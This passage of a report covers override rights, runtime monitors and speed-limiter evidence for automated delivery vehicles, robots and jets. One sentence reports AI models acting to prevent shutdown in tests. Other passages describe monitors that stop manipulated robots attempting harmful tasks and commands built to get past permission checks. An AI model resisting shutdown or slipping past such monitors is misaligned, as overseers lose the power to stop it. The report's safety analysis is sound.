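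The parcel company is the cheapest avoider when a weekly market fills one street with pedestrians. It can learn about the market from its own drivers and lower the cap there at almost no cost, while the provider would have to monitor every street in every city. The cheapest avoider therefore varies with the hazard, which supports layered override rights over giving all the powers to one party.

Liability cannot fully replace mandatory limits. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays for a serious accident, and no payment restores a life. Pedestrians cannot negotiate a lower speed with every fleet that passes them. Even when a company can pay, a court has to decide afterwards who could have prevented the accident, and it may pick the wrong person.

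Madeleine Clare Elish explains how this happens in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In an earlier paper, Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge". Perez cites legal scholars who warn that designers have an incentive to keep a human in the system even if that person cannot intervene effectively. Manheim and Homewood describe people whose job is to approve decisions the computer has already made, which gives an automated process only the appearance of oversight.

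A remote operator for the parcel company could easily end up in this position. Pressing a stop button takes almost no effort, so she may look like the cheapest avoider of every accident. Suppose she is responsible for twenty vehicles and needs five seconds to notice a hazard, find the right video feed and press the button. At 30 km/h, the vehicle travels about 42 metres in that time. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, she has only 2.4 seconds before the vehicle reaches them.

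Relying on an operator to avoid the accident means paying one person per vehicle to watch constantly, and even she might react too slowly. Once a court counts that cost, Calabresi's principle favors holding responsible either the provider, which could fit automatic braking, or the parcel company, which could lower the cap. A company that wants to hold an operator responsible should have to show that she had enough time, information from a source other than the AI, and a working control.

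The same test applies to a person inside the vehicle, such as Britain's user-in-charge. If someone who was legally reading a book loses their protection from prosecution before they have had time to understand the road ahead, their right to take control will mainly make them the person to blame.

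## Engineering tests of layered override rights

The arguments from law, theory and liability favour giving several parties different powers over the same limits. Engineers have started to test parts of such arrangements, mostly in simulation. The table shows how one could work for the delivery vehicle. The speeds and times in the table are illustrative, and a real company would have to test them on the streets where it operates.

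| Party | Power | Conditions | Duration | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone beside the vehicle | Stop | None | Until an authorised person restarts it | Time, place, video |
| The AI and the runtime monitor | Stop; slow down | The vehicle nears a limit, or a sensor fails | Until the cause clears and the operator restarts it | Sensor data and the rule that applied |
| Fire, police and ambulance crews | Close an area; move a stationary vehicle | Verified identity | Closure: a set time, which they can extend. Move: until the road is clear | Name, area, start and end |
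| Remote operator | Stop; go up to 40 km/h | Clear road, stated reason | 10 seconds | Reason, video, top speed |
| Remote operator and fire officer in charge | Send the vehicle into a closed street | Both approve; urgent need; at most 10 km/h | One trip, 90 seconds | Both names; report within an hour |
| Parcel company | Tune the speed cap and the area | Within the provider's range | Until the company changes them | Old and new values |
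| Provider | Disable a limit for a test | Two engineers approve; private ground | One hour, or until the next start | Both names, purpose, time of return |
| Licensing authority | Set the highest cap and largest area; withdraw vehicles | Published reasons | Until it revises the decision | Public register |

One person acting alone can stop the vehicle, but a limit can be loosened only for a short time, in a restricted place or with a second person's approval. The provider's row also covers a mechanic who forgets to restore a geofence after a test, because the geofence switches back on at the next start.

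### Whose command prevails

Two parties may send conflicting commands, so the scheme needs an order of precedence. Chandra, Thareja and George (2026), in *AVD*, set one out for a powered wheelchair that a carer can drive remotely. The emergency-stop button ranks first, followed by a monitor that detects obstacles, the occupant's joystick and the remote operator. The monitor can brake but can never start, resume or steer the chair, so a faulty sensor can strand the occupant but can't drive them into a road.

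Most of this order can also apply to the delivery vehicle, with the emergency services in the occupant's place and the AI's own plan at the bottom, but it needs an exception for false detections. If the monitor wrongly detects an obstacle while the vehicle is blocking an ambulance, the monitor's stop command would take priority over the crew standing next to the vehicle. A crew member with verified identity should be able to override that stop and move the vehicle at walking pace, because they can see what is in front of it.

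Colleagues of equal rank can use a simpler rule. In *A Multi-Operator Mixed-Reality Interface for Multi-Robot Control and Coordination* (2026), the first person to use a robot controls it until they become inactive, when others can take over. The rule would suit several operators in one control room, but not a fire, where an officer who arrived second would have to wait for a remote operator to finish.

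### One command, step by step

Suppose the fire service has closed a 200-metre street, and the officer in charge needs medical supplies that the vehicle is carrying. The remote operator commands the vehicle to enter the street, and the runtime monitor checks the command.

1. **Who sent it?** The command carries a digital signature, a code that only the operator's console can produce, and a serial number that prevents anyone from replaying an old copy.
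2. **Does she hold the power?** She may not send the vehicle into a closed street alone, so the monitor holds the command until the fire officer's signed approval arrives.
3. **Does a higher-ranking command conflict?** The closure outranks her, but the officer who controls it has approved this one trip. If someone has pressed the stop button, the vehicle stays where it is.
4. **When does it expire?** At 10 km/h the trip takes 72 seconds. The permission lasts 90 seconds and works once.
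5. **What if the link fails?** Outside the street, the vehicle waits and the permission lapses. Inside, it pulls over at the nearest spot that the officer has marked as clear, and needs a new permission to go further.

The second step depends on a distinction in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (2026), a design for robot fleets, between the right to request an action, the right to carry it out and the right to override a robot's other work. Holding one of these rights does not imply holding the others, and the right to direct someone does not confer that person's rights. The fire officer may direct the remote operator, who may direct the vehicle, but this alone does not entitle the officer to drive it.

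The right response to a lost link depends on whether a remote operator or the machine itself is driving. The wheelchair relies on its remote operator, so Chandra and colleagues specify that it goes into neutral half a second after the last valid message and brakes a second later. At its intended speed of under 2 km/h, it would roll less than a metre before braking. The delivery vehicle could cover 12.5 metres in the same 1.5 seconds at 30 km/h, but it has its own sensors and can drive itself to a safe place.

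*VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) examines robots whose AI turns camera images and written instructions directly into movement, and finds that some start a task when they have received no instruction. Developers therefore have to check each trained model for this problem. It is another reason to give the delivery vehicle its separate brake controller, which should hold the vehicle still while it waits.

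That controller also cannot wait for a large model to finish reasoning. The language model in the robot navigation system *NavGPT-3* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes 3 to 19 seconds per decision. At 30 km/h, the delivery vehicle would travel 25 to 158 metres in that time. NavGPT-3's safety monitor can withdraw the robot's permission to move while the model is still reasoning. Some AI models have acted to prevent a shutdown in controlled tests, so the stop should work whatever the model does.

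### Permissions that expire

In engineering, a lease is a permission that lapses unless its holder renews it. *LAP* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that run laboratory instruments, uses leases so that a crashed agent cannot block an instrument indefinitely. Each new lease has a higher number than the last, and the instrument rejects any task sent under an earlier lease. Without this check, a command delayed by a poor connection could take effect after its lease had ended.

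Riskier permissions should usually have shorter leases. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) sets the longest lease for a software agent at L/w, where L is a fixed time and w is the permission's risk weight. If L is 60 minutes, an agent may hold permission to read data (w = 1) for up to 60 minutes and permission to write it (w = 3) for up to 20. The issuer withdraws the permission when the lease ends, so the agent does not have to cooperate.

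The formula can go wrong for a vehicle. Entering a closed street is riskier than briefly driving at 40 km/h, but a five-second lease would expire while the vehicle was still among the hoses. Either the lease has to cover the whole manoeuvre or the vehicle needs a safe way to abandon it.

*From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a permission ends partway through a task. The simulation used a 30-tonne excavator that takes its work orders from a language model. Each permission covers one exact motion, works once and expires. The researchers closed the dumping site at ten moments while the machine was swinging its load or emptying its bucket, and repeated this under four digging conditions.

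| Method | Most soil dumped if the site closed before dumping | Most soil dumped if it closed during dumping | Time to settle after a stop in mid-swing | Peak load on the swing motor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check permission only at the start | 1.23 m³ | 1.23 m³ | No stop | No stop |
| Check continuously, then freeze | None | 0.24 m³ | 6.3 s | 102% of nominal limit |
| Check continuously, then make a planned stop | None | 0.33 m³ | 2.1 s | 74% of nominal limit |

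Checking permission only at the start did not prevent the excavator from delivering its full load to a site that had since closed. Freezing the machine spilled slightly less soil than the planned stop, but the planned stop was safer for anyone near the loaded arm, which swung back by only 0.05 degrees, compared with up to 24.9 degrees when the machine was frozen.

The excavator resumed only with a new permission, and it later finished the job in all 96 interrupted runs with continuous checks. The results look somewhat better than they should because the simulation paused the excavator while the computer worked out how to stop. This calculation typically took 142 milliseconds, during which the delivery vehicle would travel 1.2 metres at 30 km/h.

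Permissions also need some tolerance for small movements. One version required the machine to be exactly where it was at approval. In a separate set of 120 legitimate commands, it rejected 24 because the tool tip had drifted by 4 millimetres. The version with a tolerance accepted all 120 and blocked all 552 test commands designed to get past it. A delivery vehicle will nearly always have moved a little between a request and its approval, so the monitor should check whether the movement matters.

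### Two approvals to loosen, one person to stop

In *AuthGuard-R*, Chepuri and Srivastava (2026) match the number of approvers to the risk. One operator can approve ordinary movement, but entering a restricted area requires an operator and a supervisor, and disabling a safety interlock requires several people. They treat permission separately from safety, because a robot can carry a parcel to the wrong room without hitting anyone. They also note that a signature proves who approved a mission but not that the mission is safe.

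The benefit of a second approver depends on how independent the two people's errors are. Suppose the remote operator and the fire officer each wrongly approve one dangerous request in 20. If their errors are independent, both approve a dangerous request only once in 400 times. But if they watch the same video, and it fails to show the danger in one case in 100, both wrongly approve about one in 80. An officer standing in the street is therefore a better second approver than another operator in the control room.

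A second approver also blocks some good requests. If each approver wrongly refuses one good request in 20, about one in ten fails. That is tolerable when a refusal delays a parcel, but much less so when it keeps medical supplies from arriving.

The same arithmetic is a reason to let either person stop the vehicle alone. If each misses one danger in 20 and their errors are independent, both miss only one in 400. Requiring both to agree would leave the vehicle running in nearly one danger in ten.

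A request to loosen a limit should also need more proof than a stop request, because the vehicle can usually wait safely while the monitor checks the request, whereas every second spent checking a stop request adds to the danger. LAP lets an emergency stop through without a lease or credentials. A road fleet can do the same for the stop button on the vehicle, but not for remote stop messages. A request to loosen a limit needs proof of who sent it, a reason, a check of current conditions and, for the most serious requests, a second approver.

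A monitor that checks one command at a time can still miss the combined effect of several. Burak Oktenli warns in an opinion piece for the Modern War Institute that steps that look harmless separately can add up to serious harm. For example, a remote operator who renews a ten-second override every ten seconds has in effect raised the speed cap. The monitor should therefore count overrides and refuse more after a set number, as Washington State's speed limiter will.

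### A thousand simulated trials

Qin and colleagues tested a monitor that covers more of the scheme. It sits between an AI agent and the motors of a simulated robot, an arm on a wheeled base. The robot had six skills and worked under four sets of rules, including a strict set for spaces shared with people. In about half of the 1,000 trials, the robot attempted something it had no permission to do. The monitor intercepted 96.2% of these attempts, compared with 59.5% for a fixed list of rules.

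Two simpler filters, which check a request only before the robot starts, performed as well as the monitor. None of the three blocked a legitimate request. But the simulation clearly separated permitted from forbidden actions, and Qin and colleagues expect false rejections in real use.

The monitor's advantage appeared once the robot was moving. In the other trials, something changed partway through, such as a person coming close or the arm pressing too hard. The two filters never reacted, so the robot continued unsafely every time. It did so in 64.9% of these trials with safety checks built into each skill, and in 22.2% with the monitor.

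The 22.2% figure is weak evidence of how well a real monitor would detect danger. In the simulation, the researchers set the chance of detecting each violation at 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, depending on the rules in force. These settings average 60%, close to the 61.3% of violations that the monitor detected. When the researchers raised the detection setting to its maximum, unsafe continuation fell to zero, but in practice a more sensitive monitor also raises more false alarms.

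The monitor detected a person nearby only 24.8% of the time, mainly because it checked for people only under the rules for shared spaces. A delivery vehicle should always check for people, since a pedestrian can appear on any street. The trials are better evidence for the monitor's structure than for its accuracy. When Qin and colleagues removed the part that watches the robot at work, the system detected no violations after the robot had started, however good its earlier checks were.

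A separate test of human approval had the robot request medium- and high-risk actions in a space shared with people, some with approval and some without. The monitor blocked every unapproved request when the approval gate was in place, but all of them went ahead without it.

The computer approved or refused requests at random in this test, so the result shows that the gate follows an approval or a refusal but does not measure human judgement. A remote operator might approve a dangerous request because the previous fifty were harmless, or take so long to decide that the driver behind tries to overtake. Testing for this would require real operators, realistic workloads and some requests that they should refuse.

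If the monitor itself crashes, the design halts the robot. Qin and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause failures when time is short. The controller that brings the delivery vehicle to a safe place must therefore work without the monitor or the AI.

### Tests on physical machines

Tests on physical machines cover smaller parts of the scheme. In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025) added a separate plan check to a wheeled robot. A language model that never receives the user's messages turns general rules, such as not harming anyone, into specific ones for the robot's surroundings. A conventional program then compares the robot's plan with those rules. The researchers used manipulated instructions to request 35 harmful tasks. The robot went along with all of them without the check and none with it. It completed all ten safe tasks either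 way.

In one test, the researchers told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The check allowed the search because the robot's map contained nobody yet, then forbade the approach once a person appeared on the map. It would not protect someone the sensors missed. The plan looked harmless when the robot set off, which is also a reason to keep checking after that point.

In the F-16 flights described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the jet stayed within its limits in all 14 test scenarios, apart from a slight excess in measured g-load. A monitor continually calculates whether a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight, could still keep the jet within those limits. As the margin for doing so shrinks, the monitor blends more of the backup manoeuvre into the pilot's command.

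The delivery vehicle's monitor could slow it before a geofence in the same way. From 30 km/h, with firm braking of 4 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs about nine metres to stop, so the monitor would have to start braking at least that far from the boundary, and earlier on a wet road.

Chandra and colleagues measured their sensors on a small physical chassis, but most of the wheelchair's rules for commands and lost links have not been tested. The sensor results show how hard it is to judge a monitor that can only stop a machine. An obstacle check with a range of 1.1 metres gave a positive result in all 1,878 scans with a test object ahead, but also in all 147 scans without one, because walls and furniture were nearby. The design calls for a stopping distance of 50 centimetres instead, and nobody has yet measured how often that would halt the chair needlessly.

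### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has been in service on American fighter jets since 2014. It follows fixed rules and does not learn, so it is only a partial guide to AI. But it does take control from a trained human, and it has a record of use outside the laboratory.

Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, the system first prompts the pilot to act. If the pilot does nothing, it takes temporary control, rolls the jet upright and starts a climb at five times the force of gravity. Aviation Today (2018) reports that the F-35 version acts when the jet is within about 1.5 seconds of hitting the ground.

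Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives three requirements for the system, in order of priority.

1. **Do no harm.** It must not make the jet lose control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let pilots fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when a crash is otherwise coming.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the jet away from the ground.

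The collision-avoidance system ranks avoiding collisions last because pilots of these jets fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that kept pulling them up could cause accidents of its own, and pilots would have good reason to switch it off. Waiting until the last moment avoids most needless interventions but leaves little room for an error in the map or the jet's position.

An alert pilot can prevent the takeover by pulling up after the prompt. If the system does take over, the pilot regains control once the jet is out of danger. Any override during the climb should require a deliberate act that an unconscious pilot slumped against the controls could not perform.

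Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes one save in which a student pilot's F-16 went into a steep dive. The instructor, in another aircraft, called on the student to recover as the student's jet passed 12,320 feet. He called again two seconds later, and was making a third call when Auto GCAS pulled the jet up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The instructor understood the danger but had no control over the student's aircraft. Popular Science reports two more saves over Nevada, about six months apart, in which the pilots had passed out and could not have responded to a warning.

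The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, perhaps because the company updated its page later. AFRL and Lockheed Martin developed the system together, so neither count is independent. The individual saves are still convincing, because an unconscious pilot in a dive has almost no other way to survive. Neither count includes crashes the system failed to prevent or times it took over needlessly.

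This record supports letting the delivery vehicle's monitor brake against the remote operator's command when a collision is seconds away. It gives weaker support for letting the monitor swerve, because a jet pulling out of a dive usually climbs into empty air, while a swerving delivery vehicle could hit a cyclist in the next lane.

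## Trials of speed limiters that drivers can override

Unlike Auto GCAS, which may never take control during a pilot's career, a speed limiter intervenes on most journeys, so researchers can count how often drivers override it. Trials of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) are also the closest thing to an experiment on the right to override. Researchers have tested the same operating limit, the legal speed limit, as a warning, a soft limit and a hard limit, so the main difference between the versions is what the driver may do.

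The trials tested warnings and soft limits in ordinary traffic. The main British programme tested the hard limit only in a driving simulator, and estimated its effect on real roads from how people drove with a soft one.

### Seventy-nine drivers in Britain

A team led by Oliver Carsten at the University of Leeds lent cars with ISA to drivers in Leeds and Leicestershire. *Overall Field Trial Results* (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007) analyses data from 79 of these drivers, about half of them private motorists and half people who drove for work. Each person drove for a month without the limiter, four months with it and a final month without it.

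The limiter described in *Final Report* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) held back the engine at the speed limit and applied the brakes if the car exceeded the limit by more than 2%. The driver could override it by pressing a red button or flooring the accelerator. It came back on when the car slowed below the limit or the driver pressed a green button.

| Speed limit | Distance above the limit, first month | With ISA | Final month | Distance with ISA overridden |
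|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 13.3% |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 8.1% |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 7.7% |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 7.0% |
| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 16.3% |

The reductions on 20 and 60 mph roads could be due to chance. On other roads they are real but look small, partly because the limiter let cars drift slightly above the limit on flat or downhill stretches. The limiter had a clearer effect on the fastest driving. The speed that drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance fell from 34.7 to 32.2 mph on 30 mph roads, and from 78.0 to 73.7 mph on 70 mph roads. Drivers returned to their old habits in the final month.

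Across all roads, drivers overrode the limiter for about 9% of the distance they drove, and nearly half of the overridden distance was on 70 mph roads. Men overrode it more than women, and drivers under 40 more than older ones. People who had said beforehand that they intended to speed overrode it more than others on 70 mph roads, but about as much as others on 30 mph roads. People who drove for work overrode it less than private motorists did in town, but more on the motorway. Lai and colleagues conclude that the drivers who most needed the limiter tended to use it least.

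Drivers also overrode the limiter more often the farther they drove with it, and the researchers found no fixed point at which this levelled off. People who have owned a limiter for years may therefore override it more often than these drivers did in four months.

The default setting may matter as well. In an earlier British trial, the limiter was off until the driver switched it on, and the driver had to switch it on again whenever the speed limit changed. Drivers complied less as they grew used to the car, although that trial covered only two drives. This drop in compliance was one reason the later cars had a limiter that was on by default.

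### Four Swedish towns

Sweden ran much larger trials between 1999 and 2002, with about 4,500 vehicles. In Umeå, 3,642 vehicles had a buzzer that warned of speeding. In Borlänge, 350 cars had a system that gave drivers information and recorded their driving. In Lund, 290 cars and buses had an accelerator that pushed back at the speed limit but gave way if the driver pressed hard. In Lidköping, 220 cars had either an information system or the resisting accelerator. According to the draft *Intelligent Speed Assistance Test and Rating Protocol* (2026) from IIHS, an American research institute funded by insurers, the trials lasted more than a year and speeding violations fell with every type of system.

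Comparing the versions of the device is harder, because a difference between Umeå and Lund may come from the roads or the drivers instead. Carsten and colleagues add that only Lund systematically recorded the speeds drivers chose, and that its limiter worked automatically only inside the municipality. The Swedish trials are good evidence that both warnings and soft limits reduce speeding in towns, but much weaker evidence on where and why drivers override a limit.

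### New York City's fleet

New York's programme also involves a third party, the employer. The city's Department of Citywide Administrative Services (DCAS) began fitting limiters to municipal vehicles in 2022. The device stops the driver from accelerating past the limit but does not brake. Drivers cannot disable it, but they can press a dashboard button to lift the limit for 15 seconds, for instance when merging onto a highway.

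Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024), in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, compared 270 vehicles that had the speed limiter with 270 similar vehicles without it, over the 60 days before and 60 days after activation. They counted only time when a vehicle was near or above the speed limit, to exclude periods when traffic was too slow for speeding. In vehicles with the limiter, the share of that time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell 64%, from 3.17% to 1.14%, while in the comparison vehicles it rose from 3.13% to 3.43%. The reduction was about 50% on 25 mph streets and 82% on 50 mph roads.

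Speeding by less than 11 mph did not change, because DCAS had set the device to intervene only above that margin. The margin matched the point at which the city's speed cameras issue tickets, and DCAS later lowered it to 10 mph to help drivers avoid tickets. On a 20 mph street, an 11 mph margin allows 31 mph, at which a vehicle has 2.4 times the kinetic energy it has at 20 mph. Yahoodik and colleagues suggest a margin proportional to the speed limit, such as 20%, which would allow 24 mph on the same street. The employer's choice of margin thus had a large effect on safety, apart from any use of the override button by drivers.

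Drivers seem to have used the button sparingly. Government Fleet, a trade publication, reported about 600 presses during the first pilot of 50 vehicles. That is an average of 12 presses per vehicle, and at most two and a half hours of overriding across all of them. Most presses came in the early weeks, while drivers were trying out the device, and NYC DCAS had not yet established what prompted them. Streetsblog NYC's *City's In-House Program Proves Speed Governors Work* (2026) reports that the official in charge of the fleet gave the same account in 2026, when about 700 vehicles had limiters.

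Overriding rose with experience in Britain but apparently fell in New York. The New York drivers had less reason to press the button because they could already exceed the limit by 10 mph. They also knew their employer tracked the vehicles and could change the settings remotely. The trials cannot separate these influences from the effect of the 15-second timer.

### Freight fleets and repeat speeders

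Evaluations of other fleets also report less speeding, but most have weaker designs. In their New York evaluation, Yahoodik and colleagues report that the share of time drivers spent speeding in 20 mph zones fell from 14.9% to 1.0% on one London bus route and from 17.8% to 3.3% on another. ETSC's *New York trial confirms ISA effectiveness* reports a 62% reduction in speeding incidents for a London fleet of 360 vehicles.

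*Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management* (Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues, 2026) draws on the experience of 13 fleets that had installed limiters. Fleets that removed their limiters after a bad experience would be less likely to appear in such a study. Claims Journal's *Fleets Saw Sharp Drop in Collisions, Wear After Adopting GPS‑Based Speed Tech* (2026) reports that one carrier's preventable collisions fell by 30%. Western Express, an American haulier, reported 56% more miles per accident in the first year. Its safety director told CCJ's *U.S. fleets test emerging safety technology* that he could not credit the limiter with the whole improvement, because the company had introduced collision-mitigation technology at about the same time.

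Courts and legislators have begun to impose limiters on repeat speeders, but these schemes are too new to have produced much evidence. The closest evidence comes from a second group in New York, made up of 130 municipal vehicles with a record of speeding tickets or alerts. In the month after DCAS activated the limiters in these vehicles, the share of time spent more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 49%. Speeding by smaller amounts rose slightly.

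This result is promising but less certain than the main one, because the second group had no comparison vehicles, and vehicles chosen for an unusually bad record often do better the next month anyway. DCAS also selected vehicles rather than people, so a different employee may have been driving. An American trial of speed warnings, which IIHS summarises, recruited frequent speeders and found clear reductions in speeding while the warnings were on, but its participants had volunteered.

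In May 2026, New York State's leaders agreed to let the city require a limiter in any car that speed cameras catch at least 16 times in 12 months. Streetsblog NYC puts the number of affected drivers at about 15,000. The fleet official said the state programme would have to consider whether dangerous drivers should have the override button at all. The municipal trial can't settle that, because an employee who misuses the button may have to answer to a manager, while a private driver might face no consequence unless the state monitored the button's use. Washington State avoids relying on drivers' restraint by limiting them to three overrides a month.

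### How much safety an override costs

How much safety people lose by switching off a limiter depends on where and when they do it, as well as how far they drive without it. Suppose a limiter prevents 20% of crashes while active, and drivers switch it off for 40% of the distance they travel. If the crash risk per kilometre is constant, 60% of crashes would otherwise happen while the limiter is active, and it prevents 20% of those, or 12% of all crashes. But if drivers switch it off where and when they drive most dangerously, the switched-off distance might account for 60% of crashes. The limiter would then prevent 20% of the remaining 40%, or 8% of all crashes.

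The British researchers' estimates suggest that the loss can be far greater. They had too few drivers to measure a change in crashes, so they modelled it in three steps.

1. They took the speeds from the road trial. All driving in the four months with ISA represented the soft limit, and driving while nobody was overriding it represented the hard limit.
2. For a warning, they scaled the soft limit's effect using LAVIA, a French trial that had tested both versions.
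3. They applied published formulas that relate speed to the risk of a crash.

The table shows the injury crashes that each version would prevent if every suitable vehicle had it. The figures for all roads come from *Speed Limit Adherence and its Effect on Road Safety and Climate Change* (Carsten, Lai and colleagues, 2008), and the others come from the *Final Report*.

| Version | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads | All roads |
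|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.3% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| Soft limit | 15.0% | 8.9% | 12.0% |
| Hard limit | 39.6% | 17.6% | 28.9% |

On 30 mph roads, drivers overrode the limiter for only 8% of the distance, yet a limiter they can override has less than two-fifths of the modelled benefit of one they cannot. A limiter prevents almost no crashes in slow traffic. Nearly all its benefit comes when the driver wants to go faster, which is also when people override it. A low override rate is therefore poor evidence that letting drivers override the limiter is harmless. The worked example did not account for this, because it assumed that a limiter prevents the same share of crashes wherever it is active.

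These savings are much less certain than the measured speeds. With other formulas for crash risk, the saving on 30 mph roads ranges from 15% to 43% for the soft limit and from 34% to 64% for the hard one. The method probably overstates the saving from the hard limit. People override when the road ahead is clear, so the remaining driving includes a disproportionate amount of slow traffic. Under a real hard limit, drivers would cover those clear stretches at the speed limit. But the trial's limiter let cars drift above the limit, and a stricter one would increase the saving.

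The only direct safety measure in the British road trial was sudden hard braking, which can indicate a near miss. The cars recorded 19 such events in about 308,000 km with the limiter active and 24 in about 243,000 km without it, or roughly six and ten per 100,000 km. The rate was lower with the limiter, but with so few events the difference could easily be chance, and the researchers had no video to confirm what had happened.

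### Drivers who need to accelerate

A common objection to hard limits is that drivers sometimes have to speed up to escape danger, most clearly when overtaking. A driver passing a car doing 55 mph needs about 18 seconds to gain 40 metres at 60 mph, but only six at 70. Under a hard limit of 60 mph, a driver who misjudges the gap may be unable to finish overtaking quickly.

Carsten and colleagues tested a hard speed limit with 26 drivers in a simulator. The road had overtaking lanes between 150 and 350 metres long, which ended in a hatched area that drivers were supposed to avoid. With the hard limit on, attempts to overtake in these lanes fell from 120 to 78. Drivers who still overtook cut in more sharply, up to 20 metres closer to the car they had passed. They entered the hatched area no more often, but stayed there about a second longer when they did. The cases were too few for a statistical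 test.

Drivers attempted about as many overtakes with the soft limit (114) as without it (117), and they did not cut in more sharply. They overrode the limit on up to 75% of occasions. Since everyone drove with the hard limit first, practice may explain part of the difference between the two limits.

The hard limit led to fewer overtakes but made some of them more dangerous, and the simulator cannot show which effect would matter more on real roads. Drivers in the road trial said they felt safer with ISA in most situations but less safe when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic, even though they could override it.

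The objection is weaker for other emergencies. Studies cited by Lai and colleagues found that drivers braked in 63% to 98% of traffic conflicts, and a speed limiter never prevents braking. It also allows acceleration up to the limit, so a driver doing 20 mph in a 30 mph zone can still speed up to get clear. Overtaking is usually optional, and many drivers in the simulator stayed behind. Merging is harder to avoid, and so are errors in the speed limit the device applies. The device sometimes applied the lower limit where highways run beside local streets, so DCAS had to correct its map by hand.

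This evidence supports letting drivers override the limiter briefly more than it supports letting them disable it for a whole journey. New York's 15 seconds would be more than enough for the six-second pass at 70 mph. But the modelled savings are a reason to restrict how often drivers may use even a brief override, particularly in towns, where the hard limit has the greatest advantage.

### Volunteers, employees and AI drivers

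The private motorists in the British trial had answered newspaper advertisements and agreed to let researchers record their driving. People who hate the idea of a limiter were probably less likely to apply. The cars had a separate switch that disabled the limiter for the rest of the journey, but researchers told participants to use it only if the system failed. The trial therefore measured overriding by people who had more or less agreed not to disable the limiter. Buyers of new cars in Europe have not agreed to this, and the law lets them switch ISA off on every trip.

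New York's drivers did not volunteer, but the city owned their vehicles, chose the margin and kept the power to disable the device. A private owner decides alone, and nobody reviews the record. The result is therefore good evidence of what an employer can achieve with a fleet it controls.

The results apply even less to an AI driver. The British drivers' reasons for overriding the limiter probably included hurry, habit and the speed of surrounding traffic. An AI does not get irritated when a van follows too closely, but training or a delivery target could still favour higher speeds. A thousand vehicles running the same software may also all override the limit in the same wrong place, whereas among 79 people, a cautious driver partly offsets a reckless one.

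The lesson about the margin an employer allows above the speed limit is more likely to apply to AI-controlled vehicles. If a parcel company lets its delivery vehicle exceed a 30 km/h limit by 10 km/h, it should expect the vehicle to use the whole margin whenever that saves time, without anyone pressing an override button.

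## Surveys and field records of people switching limits off

Surveys include drivers who, unlike those in the speed-limiter trials, are free to switch a system off and have made no commitment to a researcher. Most surveys cover driver assistance in general, including lane keeping and emergency braking as well as speed limits. The results depend on what drivers remember and are willing to admit, and they rarely distinguish drivers who switch a system off for one awkward stretch of road from those who leave it off all year.

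### Truck drivers

The German Road Safety Council (DVR, 2026) commissioned a survey of 507 truck drivers. According to Trans.info's *More than half of truck drivers disable driver assistance systems*, 59% of them switch assistance systems off at least some of the time (19% frequently and 40% occasionally). ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) reports that 56% turn off lane keeping, which steers a drifting vehicle back into its lane, compared with 16% for intelligent speed assistance (ISA), 15% for adaptive cruise control, 8% for turning assistants and 5% for emergency braking.

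Accounts of the survey differ on what the 56% did. DVR describes them as regularly deactivating lane keeping, whereas Trans.info describes them as not using it regularly. A driver who switches it off at every set of roadworks fits the first description but perhaps not the second. BG Verkehr's *Fahrerassistenzsysteme*, a safety card from the German transport insurer, tells drivers to leave assistance on but allows them to switch off lane keeping briefly where old and new road markings overlap. They should then reactivate it as soon as possible, which they have to remember to do.

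DVR puts much of the blame on poor training. About 32% of the drivers had received no briefing on their systems, 45% had learned about them from colleagues, and only 24% had formal instruction. Better training would probably help, but these percentages do not show that trained drivers switch systems off less. Nearly all of these drivers leave emergency braking on despite their poor briefing. It seldom intervenes, and its purpose is obvious when it does, while lane keeping may tug at the wheel many times a day. DVR also notes that drivers leave lane keeping off when they see no benefit in it, cannot tell why it intervened or feel patronised. Almost 80% of the drivers consider assistance systems useful, yet 53% find the warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

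An earlier survey by the insurer Allianz found that similar shares of truck and van drivers switch off safety assistance systems. Motor Transport's *Half of UK truck drivers switch off safety assistance systems* explains that the survey counted drivers who do so "often" or "sometimes". CV Show News' *Drivers are switching off useful safety systems* (2024) gives the shares as 54% in Britain and France, 50% in Germany, 48% in Spain and 47% in Italy.

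### Car owners in Britain and Europe

The British consumer organisation Which? had a polling firm survey 1,561 car owners in January 2025, with answers weighted to represent the adult population. Which? magazine gives the sample as 1,584. Just over half of the owners whose cars had any of five assistance systems switched one or more off at least some of the time. The figure was 46% for speed assistance, 42% for lane keeping and 34% for emergency braking.

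Most people who disabled speed assistance felt they did not need it, while half of those who disabled lane keeping found it dangerous, annoying or distracting. One 75-year-old owner said her steering wheel suddenly turned as she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars.

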